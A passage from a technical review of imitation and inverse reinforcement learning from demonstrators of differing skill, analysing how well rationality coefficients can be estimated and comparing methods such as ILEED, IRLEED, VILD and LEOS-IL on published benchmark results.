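Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan had earlier proposed rating players by Bayesian inference, a method they described as more accurate in principle than Elo. Such a method starts with a range of possible skill levels and, after each move, multiplies the weight on each level by the probability that a player of that level would make the move. The three-move position shows how much the strength of the evidence can vary between moves. Suppose we want to know whether someone is the first player in the table or the third. Each best move multiplies the odds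 that it is the first player by only 1.08, while choosing the worst move once multiplies the odds that it is the third by about 150. It would take 63 best moves in such positions to cancel out one worst move.

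## Few demonstrations per person

A volunteer may supply only a few dozen decisions, far fewer than each demonstrator supplied in the LEOS-IL tests. That is often too few to measure skill well, even if the learner already knows the good policy or the true reward and only has to estimate skill.

### What one choice reveals

Under Boltzmann choice, a person facing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ picks the better one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. A correct choice makes the log-likelihood rise with $\beta$ at a rate of $\Delta(1-p)$, and a mistake makes it fall at a rate of $\Delta p$. The average square of this slope is the Fisher information, which measures how much one choice tells us about $\beta$:

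$$I = p\,\Delta^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,\Delta^2p^2 = \Delta^2\,p(1-p).$$

After $n$ choices, the standard error of the best-fitting coefficient is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$. With a gap of 1 point, this gives:

| True $\beta$ | Chance of a mistake per choice | Standard error after 50 choices | No mistakes in 10 choices | No mistakes in 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.32 | 4% | almost never |
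| 2 | 12% | 0.44 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.06 | 83% | 40% |

For a person with a coefficient of 2, fifty choices give a 95% range of about 1.1 to 2.9. Someone at the bottom of that range picks the better action 76% of the time, and someone at the top picks it 95% of the time.

Skilled people are harder to measure because they make so few mistakes. With no mistakes at all, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, since any increase in $\beta$ makes a perfect record a little more probable. In general, $k$ mistakes in $n$ choices with a gap of 1 give an estimate of $\log\big((n-k)/k\big)$. Ten choices by a person whose true coefficient is 2 lead to these estimates:

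| Mistakes in 10 choices | Probability | Estimated $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | infinite |
| 1 | 38% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.4 |
| 3 or more | 11% | 0.85 or less |

No result of ten choices gives an estimate between 2.2 and infinity, so this test can't identify a person with a coefficient of 3.

In practice, gradient training never brings the coefficient of a person with a perfect record to infinity. The coefficient keeps rising, ever more slowly, until training stops, so the reported value depends on the length of training. In IRLEED, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise only the private rewards, so no penalty limits the coefficients. Mixture weights have a milder form of the same problem, because they can't exceed 1. In LEOS-IL, for example, ten good pairs out of ten give a weight of exactly 1.

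### Easy choices and close calls

The size of the gap matters as much as the number of choices. For a person with a coefficient of 2, we can work out how many choices it takes to reach the same standard error of 0.44:

| Gap between the two actions | Chance of a mistake | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 2,121 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 107 |
| 1 | 12% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 237 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 4,626 |

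Experts and novices both choose almost at random when the gap in value between two actions is tiny, and almost nobody errs when it is huge. The most informative gap is about $2.4/\beta$, at which the person errs 8% of the time. A good test therefore gives stronger players choices between actions that are closer in value. With more than two actions, the information in a choice is the variance of the action values, weighted by how often the person picks each action.

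Mixture weights are easier to work with because they don't depend on the gaps, but estimating them also takes more data than one might expect. Suppose each decision has four possible actions and the shared policy always takes the one correct action. A person with a weight of 0.9 is right 92.5% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.8 is right 85% of the time. In 50 decisions, we expect 3.75 mistakes from the better person and 7.5 from the other.

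The standard errors of their estimated weights are 0.05 and 0.07, so the true difference of 0.1 is only 1.2 times the standard error of the estimated difference. The better person makes more mistakes than the other about 8% of the time, and they tie about 6% of the time. Separating them by two standard errors takes 140 decisions from each person.

### Why 50 steps are not 50 choices

A recording of 50 steps usually contains much less information than 50 well-chosen decisions. Many steps reveal little because one option is far better than the other, such as walking on rather than turning back when halfway down a corridor. Others reveal little because the options are about equally good, as two ways around an empty room may be.

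Errors can also last for many steps. Boltzmann choice assumes that a person chooses afresh at every step, so an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely, given the state. But somebody who misreads a map may walk twelve steps the wrong way because of one mistake. If each of those steps scores 1 point less than turning around, a model with a coefficient of 2 counts twelve mistakes and gives the detour a probability of about one in 120 billion. A single detour can ruin the estimate of a good demonstrator's skill. Likewise, the model can count one lucky first guess as a dozen good decisions.

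Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of repetition. If $m$ trajectories have $T$ steps each, and errors at any two steps of the same trajectory have a correlation of $r$, then the data are worth about

$$\frac{mT}{1+(T-1)r}$$

independent choices. Ten trajectories of 50 steps with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 85 choices instead of 500. Making each trajectory twice as long raises this only to 92, while recording twice as many trajectories raises it to 169. To measure somebody's skill, it is therefore usually better to ask for several short attempts than one long one.

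### Borrowing information from the group

We could avoid infinite estimates by giving everybody the same coefficient, but then we would learn nothing about individuals. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, describes partial pooling as a compromise between one shared value and entirely separate ones. With partial pooling, each person has their own value, and all the values come from a common distribution.

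Suppose Lena makes no mistakes in ten choices with a gap of 1. Other people's choices suggest that a quarter of the group have a coefficient of 1, half have 2 and a quarter have 4. We multiply each share by the probability of a perfect record and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

| Coefficient | Share of the group | Probability of ten correct choices | Probability for Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
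| 1 | 25% | 4.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% | 39% |
| 4 | 25% | 83% | 58% |

Lena's average coefficient is now 3.1 instead of infinity. Pooling also raises low estimates. For someone with three mistakes in ten, the estimate rises from 0.85 under maximum likelihood to 1.4.

Pooling can also change the ranking if people have given different amounts of data. Suppose Musa makes eight mistakes in 200 choices. Maximum likelihood gives him 3.2 and ranks him below Lena. The pooled estimate is 4.0, which puts him above her. This seems right, because Musa has shown over 200 choices that he rarely errs, while Lena's ten correct choices could easily be luck.

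If the group's coefficients and the estimation errors both follow normal distributions, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the group's mean. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true coefficients in the group. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a coefficient near 2, the person's own estimate gets a weight of 21% after ten choices, 57% after fifty and 84% after two hundred.

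A full hierarchical model estimates the group's distribution and the individual values together from everyone's choices. This is common in psychology. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) justifies the approach by assuming that participants in a group are similar but not identical, so data about one person carry some information about the others. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) used it to estimate a sensitivity parameter $\beta$ from gambling choices. Each participant's sensitivity came from a lognormal distribution whose median could lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 30, and the group's data constrained extreme individual values. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimated a similar choice parameter for each participant this way, on the grounds that the results can be more robust than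 maximum likelihood estimates.

Pooling pulls the skill estimate for an unusually good demonstrator towards the average until that person has given enough data, which is a drawback for imitation learning because that demonstrator is the most useful one to identify. With few demonstrators, the spread of skill in the group is also uncertain. Even if we knew the exact skills of five people drawn from a normal distribution, our estimate of its standard deviation would have an error of about 35%.

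Partial pooling doesn't always prevent extreme estimates. *A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023) fitted a model of how drivers follow the car in front, with separate parameters for each driver. Pooling moved some drivers' estimates towards the group's average and pushed others well away from it. The estimates of drivers' desired speeds were reasonable, but some of those for comfortable braking were absurd. The average prediction error was slightly higher than without pooling, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Pooling needs data that are informative enough to estimate the group's distribution, and these data probably weren't for braking.

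### Little work pools skill under a shared reward

Partial pooling would suit imitation learning from many people who each give a few demonstrations. But hardly any published work applies it to people who share one unknown reward and differ in skill.

The methods that come closest each lack one part:

- Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's 2011 model pools the coefficients, but it has no shared reward to learn.
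- Lerner's model has a shared reward, but its prior treats people's coefficients as independent, so one person's skill says nothing directly about another's.
- Kleine Büning and colleagues put an exponential prior on the coefficient, but they estimate it for one partner only.
- *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) has a promising title, but its hierarchy describes observations, not differences between people.

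A fixed prior like the exponential one is enough to prevent infinite estimates, but the researcher has to decide in advance how much shrinkage it applies. A group-level distribution instead adjusts the shrinkage to how much the demonstrators differ.

Computation may explain part of the gap. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* notes that partial pooling usually takes a lot of computation, and many Bayesian IRL methods already solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. Newer methods can handle hierarchical models with more than 250,000 separate sets of individual parameters, so computation may become less of an obstacle. Even without pooling, reporting the uncertainty of each estimate would help. Beliaev and colleagues list uncertainty about skill as future work for ILEED.

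### Measuring skill on a known reward

If the demonstrators are still available, we can test them before asking them to teach. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tell a person what reward to pursue, record their behaviour, and find the rationality coefficient that best explains it. Since the reward is known, the coefficient has a definite scale. The robot then uses that coefficient to interpret the same person's behaviour when it doesn't know the reward.

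The simulations used a ten-by-ten grid with tiles in four colours. Each reward assigned a value to each colour, and the robot considered 1,000 possible rewards. It could learn from three kinds of feedback: a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, or a decision about when to stop the robot. Calibration used four known rewards chosen at random, with five requests for feedback on each. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward.

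Ghosal and colleagues found that when the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted coefficient led to much better behaviour than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. The mean error of the fitted coefficients was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stopping decisions.

The mean error of 0.06 for 20 comparisons is surprisingly low. Even if every comparison had the most informative gap, the standard error would be about a third of the true coefficient, so an error that low would be plausible only for coefficients below about 0.2, which describe people who choose almost at random. Ghosal and colleagues don't state which true coefficients the averages cover, so these figures don't show that 20 comparisons are enough to measure a skilled person. The low error for 20 demonstrations is less surprising because they contain many more choices.

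### Why guessing too high does more harm

A coefficient that is too high makes the robot treat mistakes as deliberate choices. Suppose it is deciding between two rewards. Action A is better by 1 point under the first, and action B is better by 1 point under the second. The first reward is correct, but the person's true coefficient is 0.5, so they pick A only 62% of the time. In five choices, they pick B more often than A about 28% of the time.

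If the person picks B three times and A twice, a robot that assumes the correct coefficient gives the wrong reward a probability of 62%. A robot that assumes a coefficient of 5 gives it 99.3%, and one that assumes 0.1 gives it 52%. All three favour the wrong reward, but the robot that assumes 5 is so certain that it has almost no reason to ask another question.

Ghosal and colleagues give a more general argument. If somebody picks an option that is worse than the best one by $\delta$ under the true reward $r^*$, then the probability of that choice $c$ satisfies

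$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le e^{-\hat\beta\,\delta}.$$

The evidence against the true reward therefore grows very quickly as the assumed coefficient $\hat\beta$ rises. A higher $\hat\beta$ also concentrates the robot's belief on fewer rewards, so the robot is more confident when it is wrong.

They add that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever coefficient the robot assumes. This claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule. Suppose a red tile is worth 0.8 and a blue tile 0.6, and the person picks red. With an assumed coefficient of 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 55%. A reward that makes red worth 0.71 and blue −0.71 gives the same choice a probability of 80%, so that reward fits better.

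If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward ranks their choices first, so those choices can never rule out the true reward. If the robot assumes too low a coefficient for such a person, the main effect is that it learns from them more slowly.

The experiments fit this weaker version. When the default was lower than the true coefficient, the robot behaved about as well as it did with the true coefficient, but the reward values it recovered were less accurate. Guessing low is therefore fairly safe if the aim is good behaviour, but less so if the aim is to learn the reward itself.

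### People with consistent biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose errors did not fit Boltzmann choice. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, some cared mainly about the most intense moments of a trajectory, and some overestimated the chance of good or bad outcomes. The robot's model of people did not include these biases, and the robot could adjust only the coefficient.

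In learning from demonstrations, fitting the coefficient helped when people were short-sighted or focused on intense moments, but not when they were optimistic. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, the robot lost 37% of the possible gain over random behaviour with the default coefficient, 11% with the fitted one and 5% when it knew the exact biases. These averages had standard errors of about 10 percentage points, so the 11% and 5% are not clearly different. In many of the other tests, however, the robot did much worse with the fitted coefficient than when it knew the exact bias.

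Calibration carries over to a new reward better for some biases than for others, which partly explains the difference. A short-sighted person's best-fitting coefficient was nearly the same under every reward, so a value from the calibration tasks still applied. An optimist's coefficient varied more from one reward to another. Under some extreme biases, every possible reward explained the person's behaviour about equally well, so no coefficient could help the robot find the right reward.

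In these tests, the fitted coefficient is a useful measure of how far to trust a person's choices, but not a good measure of their skill. All the simulated people had a coefficient of 1 relative to their own distorted values, so a lower fitted value partly reflects the bias.

### Choosing what to ask

When the robot can make only a few requests of each person, the kind of feedback matters too. Demonstrations offer a wider choice of behaviour than comparisons, so they can reveal more about the reward, and Ghosal and colleagues found that they do when people are skilled. They also found that comparisons reveal more when people are very noisy. A noisy demonstrator often wanders into behaviour that reveals little about the reward, whereas the robot can choose two trajectories that differ in an informative way.

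The researchers tested this with seven people, aged 21 to 58, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, split evenly across five rewards. For each reward, they fitted the coefficients on the other four. They made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. The game ran at six steps a second, and if a person pressed nothing, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. Half a second of hesitation could produce three wrong steps in a row, which would count as three separate mistakes under Boltzmann choice.

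Fitted coefficients improved learning from demonstrations compared with the default of 1 ($p=0.02$). They made no detectable difference to learning from comparisons ($p=0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback ($p=0.0001$).

The tests treated the 35 results as independent, but each person supplied five of them and the calibration data overlapped, so the p-values are probably too small. The study still provides some evidence that about 20 calibration tasks per person can be useful with real people, even if the tasks don't measure skill precisely.

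Calibration isn't possible for recordings that already exist. Even a willing demonstrator has to adopt a reward that somebody else has chosen, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. A robot operator can easily follow instructions to avoid red tiles, but a reward for comfortable driving would be harder to write down.

### A deliberately low guess

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how the harm from a wrong coefficient depends on the amount of data. Their method, QVIRL, takes the coefficient as given, estimates a distribution over the values of actions, and derives a distribution over rewards from it. They simulated demonstrators with four different coefficients, from nearly random to optimal. For each demonstrator, they ran QVIRL assuming each of the four coefficients in turn. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations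 and 30 random seeds.

The measure was how much less likely the learner was than the demonstrator to choose the best action. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a coefficient below the true one. With more demonstrations, the true coefficient explained the results better, but a slightly low guess still seemed safer than a slightly high one.

This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding, but it is odd from a Bayesian point of view. If the prior and the choice rule are right, exact inference should do best on average with the true coefficient, however little data there is. The advantage of a low coefficient may come from QVIRL's approximations or from the measure itself. A low coefficient keeps the learner closer to its prior, which could stop it from overfitting to one or two trajectories. Using one is a practical precaution, and its advantage is not evidence that the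 demonstrators were less skilled.

We therefore want coefficient estimates as close to the truth as possible when comparing people, but may prefer to err on the low side when learning a reward. Partial pooling lowers Lena's infinite estimate, which helps with both, but it also raises the estimate of the person with three mistakes from 0.85 to 1.4. If that person really is unskilled, overestimating their coefficient does more harm than underestimating it would. A learner could guard against this by using a value near the lower end of each person's plausible range.

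Knowing the coefficient doesn't make up for a shortage of demonstrations. In another of Bajgar and colleagues' tests, the learner was given the demonstrator's true coefficient and five demonstrations of up to five steps in an eight-by-eight grid. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal, QVIRL scored 71, and a slower method that samples from the exact distribution over rewards scored 75. Most of the remaining uncertainty was about the reward in places the demonstrator hadn't visited.

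### How much data each person supplied

The main experiments differ widely in how much they recorded from each demonstrator:

| Experiment | Demonstrators | Data from each |
|---|---|---|
| ILEED, robot arm | 6 people | 50 demonstrations |
| ILEED, three specialists | 3 simulated | about 3,300 state–action pairs |
| ILEED, test of restarts | 10 simulated | about 100 state–action pairs |
| IRLEED, grid world | 5 simulated | 40 trajectories |
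| IRLEED, Hopper | 3 simulated | 1 trajectory |
| LEOS-IL | 6 simulated | 5,000 state–action pairs |
| Ghosal and colleagues, user study | 7 people | 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons |

These amounts are hard to compare because a demonstration may contain a few decisions or hundreds. For the robot arm, the precision of the skill estimate depends on how independent the steps are. Suppose an operator gives 50 demonstrations of 200 steps each and has a skill of 0.25 in ILEED's continuous model. The standard error is about 0.004 if every step counts as an independent observation of one movement, and about 0.05 if each demonstration counts only once. The true standard error is probably between these values.

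LEOS-IL's 5,000 pairs are closer to independent observations, because Pan and colleagues produced them by mixing two policies. A real recording of that length would usually contain less information about skill.

In the Hopper test, the most extreme case, Beliaev and Pedarsani took one trajectory from each of three policies, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. Differences that large are easy to detect from one trajectory, but the skill parameter then describes that trajectory as much as the demonstrator. A good policy that fell over early by chance would look the same as a bad one, and only a second trajectory from the same policy could help to tell them apart.

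## Whether estimating skill gives a better policy

A learner that estimates skill should be compared with two simpler approaches. One pools all the data and ignores who produced it. The other copies only the best demonstrator, which works only if somebody already knows who that is. Most published comparisons are with pooling, which is easy to beat when much of the data is poor.

### What there is to gain

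Suppose two people turn a robot's wrist towards the same correct angle, with independent errors that average zero. A learner sees one turn from each person and estimates the correct angle. If it knows how skilled each person is, its best estimate weights each turn by the inverse of that person's error variance. The table gives the typical error of each approach.

| Typical errors of the two people | Copy the better person | Plain average | Average weighted by skill |
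|---|---|---|---|
| 1° and 1° | 1° | 0.71° | 0.71° |
| 1° and 2° | 1° | 1.12° | 0.89° |
| 1° and 10° | 1° | 5.02° | 0.995° |

Estimating the skill of two demonstrators clearly beats both averaging them equally and copying the better one only when their skill differs moderately. If they are equally good, averaging beats copying either of them, but knowing their skill adds nothing. If one is much worse, knowing their skill avoids the very bad policy that equal averaging would give, but the result is almost the same as copying the better demonstrator.

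The VILD experiments used ten simulated demonstrators with constant noise levels ranging from 0.01 to 1.0, which is close to the case in the last row. If each demonstrator gives one action in the same state, the plain average of those actions has a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.0100 for the best demonstrator alone and 0.0097 for the weighted average.

A learner can also beat its best demonstrator by combining people's strengths, which requires working out where each person is good. ILEED did this with three specialists, earning 0.70 when the best of them earned 0.44. However a learner does it, it can beat its best demonstrator only if that demonstrator makes errors that lower their score.

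### Random errors in grid worlds

Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with behavioural cloning on groups of ten simulated demonstrators. Competent demonstrators followed a good policy 99% of the time, and the others followed it 1% of the time and otherwise acted at random. The table gives average returns over 20 trials. The maximum return is about 1.

| | One competent: cloning | One competent: ILEED | All ten competent: cloning | All ten competent: ILEED |
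|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Lava | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Obstacles | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Unlock | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

With one competent demonstrator in ten, ILEED was far better than cloning in Obstacles and Unlock. But it was also much better there when all ten were equally competent, so part of its advantage must come from something other than favoring better demonstrators. Its random-choice term may help by limiting how much a few odd actions can distort the policy. A version of ILEED without demonstrator identities could test this, but Beliaev and colleagues ran one only in the three-specialist experiment, where it did no better than cloning.

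In Lava, a policy that acts at random nine times out of ten earned 0.05, yet a policy cloned from data of about that quality earned 0.95. The cloned policy probably took its most likely action in each state, which removes evenly spread errors without any skill estimates.

The gains were small when the demonstrators' skills were spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. ILEED earned 0.90 in Obstacles, compared with 0.80 for cloning, and 0.78 in Unlock, compared with 0.79 for cloning.

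Beliaev and colleagues also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy in the simulator until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'. With one competent demonstrator, GAIL earned 0.96 in Unlock, compared with ILEED's 0.57. But it was erratic, earning only 0.01 there when skills were evenly spread. They ran GAIL once per setting, while ILEED and cloning had 20 restarts per trial.

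### Recordings of people

The best test with human demonstrators uses the robot-arm recordings of two better, two okay and two worse operators from the public Robomimic collection. Beliaev and colleagues gave each operator a single skill value and compared ILEED with recurrent cloning, which uses a network that retains information from earlier steps. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs.

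| Operators in the data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |
| Average of the seven | 61.6% | 66.4% | 4.8 |

The gains are largest when both operators come from the same skill group, and they disappear when the data include all six operators. If the gains came from telling good operators from bad ones, they should be largest when the data mix the two. The two operators in a group may still have differed in skill, but it seems more likely that most of the gain came from something else. For example, adjustable variances might make training on small datasets more stable. Beliaev and colleagues also copied the cloning results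 from the original Robomimic study instead of rerunning them, so small differences in training could matter too.

Recurrent cloning succeeded 66.0% of the time when trained on the better operators' data and 78.0% when trained on everyone's, so the benefit of four more people's recordings outweighed their lower quality. With everyone's data and no skill estimates, it also did better than ILEED did with only the better operators' data.

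In the chess experiment, ILEED played better than cloning, but both played badly. ILEED lost an average of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Beliaev and colleagues counted a position with an unavoidable checkmate as a loss of 100 pawns, so a crude reading of these averages is that ILEED blunders into such a position on about 3% of moves and cloning on about 4%.

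Another approach scores individual demonstrations instead of people, which can separate a good operator's failed attempt from their successful ones. Pan and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. *Learning to Discern* (2023) uses a few quality grades to find good demonstrations across different styles. *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2024) learns a reward from people's pairwise preferences and uses it to reweight the data. Both methods need human judgements that ILEED does not require.

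### Noise in the performed action

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD on four simulated robots, each with ten demonstrators. The noise in the demonstrators' actions was either constant, as VILD assumes, or varying, which makes VILD's noise model incorrect. They also ran VILD with and without drawing more data from the demonstrators it estimated to be more skilled. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL is a useful comparison because VILD reduces to it if every demonstrator performs exactly the action they intend.

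| | Best demonstrator | Ordinary IRL | VILD, equal sampling | VILD, sampling by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, constant noise | 4,311 | 1,192 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| Ant, constant | 3,985 | 731 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Walker2d, constant | 4,651 | 1,795 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid, constant | 5,220 | 3,038 | 4,840 | 3,781 |
| HalfCheetah, varying noise | 4,362 | 177 | 1,159 | 4,394 |
| Ant, varying | 3,758 | 775 | 1,072 | 3,396 |
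| Walker2d, varying | 4,695 | 752 | 1,244 | 3,115 |
| Humanoid, varying | 5,195 | 4,132 | 3,610 | 4,600 |

Averaged over the four robots, equal sampling gives 2,562 points with the correct noise model and 1,771 with the incorrect one. Sampling by skill gives 3,882 and 3,876. An incorrect noise model therefore harms VILD's inferences about what the demonstrators intended, but it has little effect on the score once the learner takes most of its data from the more skilled demonstrators.

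Sampling by skill also accounts for most of the gain over ordinary IRL. With constant noise, modelling the noise adds about 870 points on average and sampling adds another 1,320. With varying noise, the two steps add about 310 and 2,100. Since accurate estimates would make VILD sample from the steadiest demonstrator 95% of the time, its success may come mainly from finding one or two good demonstrators and ignoring the others. Training ordinary IRL on the steadiest demonstrator alone would have tested this, but Tangkaratt and colleagues don't report doing so.

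Sampling by skill did harm only on Humanoid with constant noise. The steadiest demonstrator earned 4,315 points, while three noisier ones each earned over 5,100. VILD's sampling still favoured the steadiest because it measures skill by noise, not return. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the sampling slightly biases the reward updates.

VILD beat its best demonstrator only on HalfCheetah, and by less than 6%. We would expect this when one demonstrator is nearly perfect.

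Tangkaratt and colleagues also added skill estimation to behavioural cloning, using the same noise model but no learned reward. This did better than plain cloning and about as well as a method that filters out hard-to-fit examples, but worse than VILD with sampling by skill. In the published version of the VILD paper, *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) attribute such failures to compounding error, which knowing which demonstrators to copy doesn't prevent.

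### Different mistakes about the reward

Beliaev and Pedarsani found that IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more reward on average than one from ordinary IRL across their 121 grid-world settings. The gain was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but misjudged the reward. Their errors about the reward were drawn independently around zero, so averaging the errors of five demonstrators would reduce the typical size by a factor of about 2.2. When the demonstrators were imprecise, both methods could do well, probably because scattered mistakes also average out in pooled data.

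They next tested Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with three simulated demonstrators per dataset. The table gives returns relative to the best demonstrator's for learners that had only recordings and could not play the game. Pooled IRL here is inverse soft-Q learning, the algorithm they built IRLEED on.

| Demonstrators | Pooled IRL | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise, with private errors | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
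| Imprecise, no private errors | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Precise, with private errors | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Precise, no private errors | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all three imperfect settings. With access to the game, it also beat the best demonstrator by about 30% in both settings with private errors. But the best demonstrator in those settings was mediocre. In the first row, that demonstrator averaged 171 points, so IRLEED's ratio of 1.34 means it earned roughly 230, less than the 277 that the best demonstrator earned in the clean data.

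ILEED did worse than pooling when the demonstrators were precise but had private errors. Its model treats every departure from the shared policy as random scatter, but these demonstrators always chose the action that looked best to them.

For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani mixed recordings from a trained program with recordings of people.

| | Pooled IRL | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
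| Space Invaders, program only | 754 | 783 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 755 | 802 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 8,092 | 5,926 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and people | 8,182 | 5,511 | 9,336 |

IRLEED gained 16–18% from the human data, while pooled IRL gained almost nothing. The people played better than the program, with average returns of 1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 against 14,760 in Qbert. Their recordings were hard to use because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing from the simulator. If IRLEED gave the people a low precision, that precision reflected how well their recordings matched the simulator, not how well they played. All the learned policies performed much worse than either source.

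With one Hopper trajectory from each of three policies, IRLEED again did better than pooled IRL. Training on the best trajectory alone did better still, but that requires knowing which trajectory is best.

### Errors from a real weaker policy

Pan and colleagues reran ILEED on simulated robots whose errors came from a half-trained policy instead of random noise. Half the data were good in the wide test, and a tenth were good in the narrow one. The table gives returns averaged over the last five saved policies.

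| | Weak policy | Cloning | ILEED | GAIL | LEOS-IL | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wide | 1,266 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah, wide | 4,030 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, wide | 42 | 21 | 17 | 77 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d, wide | 554 | 308 | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 5,639 |
| Ant, narrow | 1,266 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
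| HalfCheetah, narrow | 4,030 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, narrow | 42 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d, narrow | 554 | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

ILEED did about as well as cloning, and neither did much better than the weak policy. On HalfCheetah, cloning did worse when half the data were good than when only a tenth were, probably because a robot that switches between two ways of running does worse than one that sticks to the poorer way.

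ILEED's noise model can explain the near-tie. Suppose that in some state the good policy pushes a joint with a force of +1 and the weak policy with a force of −1, both very consistently. If ILEED's shared policy is a single normal distribution, the best fit to the six demonstrators in the wide test is centred on 0. Every recorded push is then the same distance from the centre, so every demonstrator gets the same skill. If the shared policy has a peak at each force instead, widening the peaks makes every demonstrator's data less likely, so they all get the maximum skill. In both cases, ILEED amounts to behavioural cloning.

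In the narrow test, a single normal distribution would centre near the weak policy's push. The person who follows the weak policy most often would then get the highest skill estimate. LEOS-IL avoids both problems because it has a second policy for the mistakes.

The developers of a rival method ran these tests and created data that fit their own model exactly, as Beliaev and colleagues had done for ILEED. LEOS-IL also trained in the simulator for about 3 million steps, while ILEED saw only the recordings. Simulator access can't fully explain LEOS-IL's advantage over ILEED, because GAIL had it too and did poorly. But Pan and colleagues did not test VILD or IRLEED, which can both use a simulator and estimate skill.

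The results also depend on which saved policy is used. On Swimmer in the wide test, ILEED's last five policies averaged 17 points, but its best policy during training earned 345, slightly more than the good policy. Cloning's best earned 329. Both methods' policies then got worse, and a user without access to the true reward would not have known when to stop. On Ant, even the best saved policies earned only about 2,100–2,200 points, so stopping at the right time would not have closed the gap.

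The Lunar Lander results support the main finding. Two of ILEED's developers also found that it performed the same as pooling or worse when errors were consistent instead of random.

### How much accurate estimates matter

LEOS-IL's good returns don't depend on accurate skill estimates. In the narrow Ant test, its estimates were about 0.1 too high, roughly doubling the average skill, yet its return was only slightly lower than in the wide test. Its return was also higher with two demonstrators (6,051) than with four (5,637), even though its mean error was larger (0.14 versus 0.058). When Pan and colleagues gave LEOS-IL the true skill levels, returns improved only marginally in the narrow test, and only on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

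Much of this robustness comes from the relabelling step during policy training. Pan and colleagues supplied the true share of good pairs for this step. In the narrow Ant test, before relabelling, only 52% of the pairs labelled good were correctly labelled, and after it, 98% were. Without relabelling, the return fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

The result depends heavily on that share. The true value in the narrow test was 0.10:

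| Share of pairs treated as good | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on Ant | 5,888 | 5,932 | 3,663 | 1,757 |

At 0.20, at least half of the selected pairs must be bad, because there aren't enough good ones. A user with real recordings would naturally substitute the average of LEOS-IL's own skill estimates for the true share. In this test that average was 0.197, which would have led to a return of about 1,760. So the inaccurate skill estimates did no harm only because the learner didn't have to rely on them for this setting.

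Guessing the share too low is much safer than guessing it too high. In the narrow test, using half the true share worked almost as well as using the true share. In the wide test, where the true share was 0.5, a setting of 0.1 earned 5,404 points, while 0.6 earned only 3,641.

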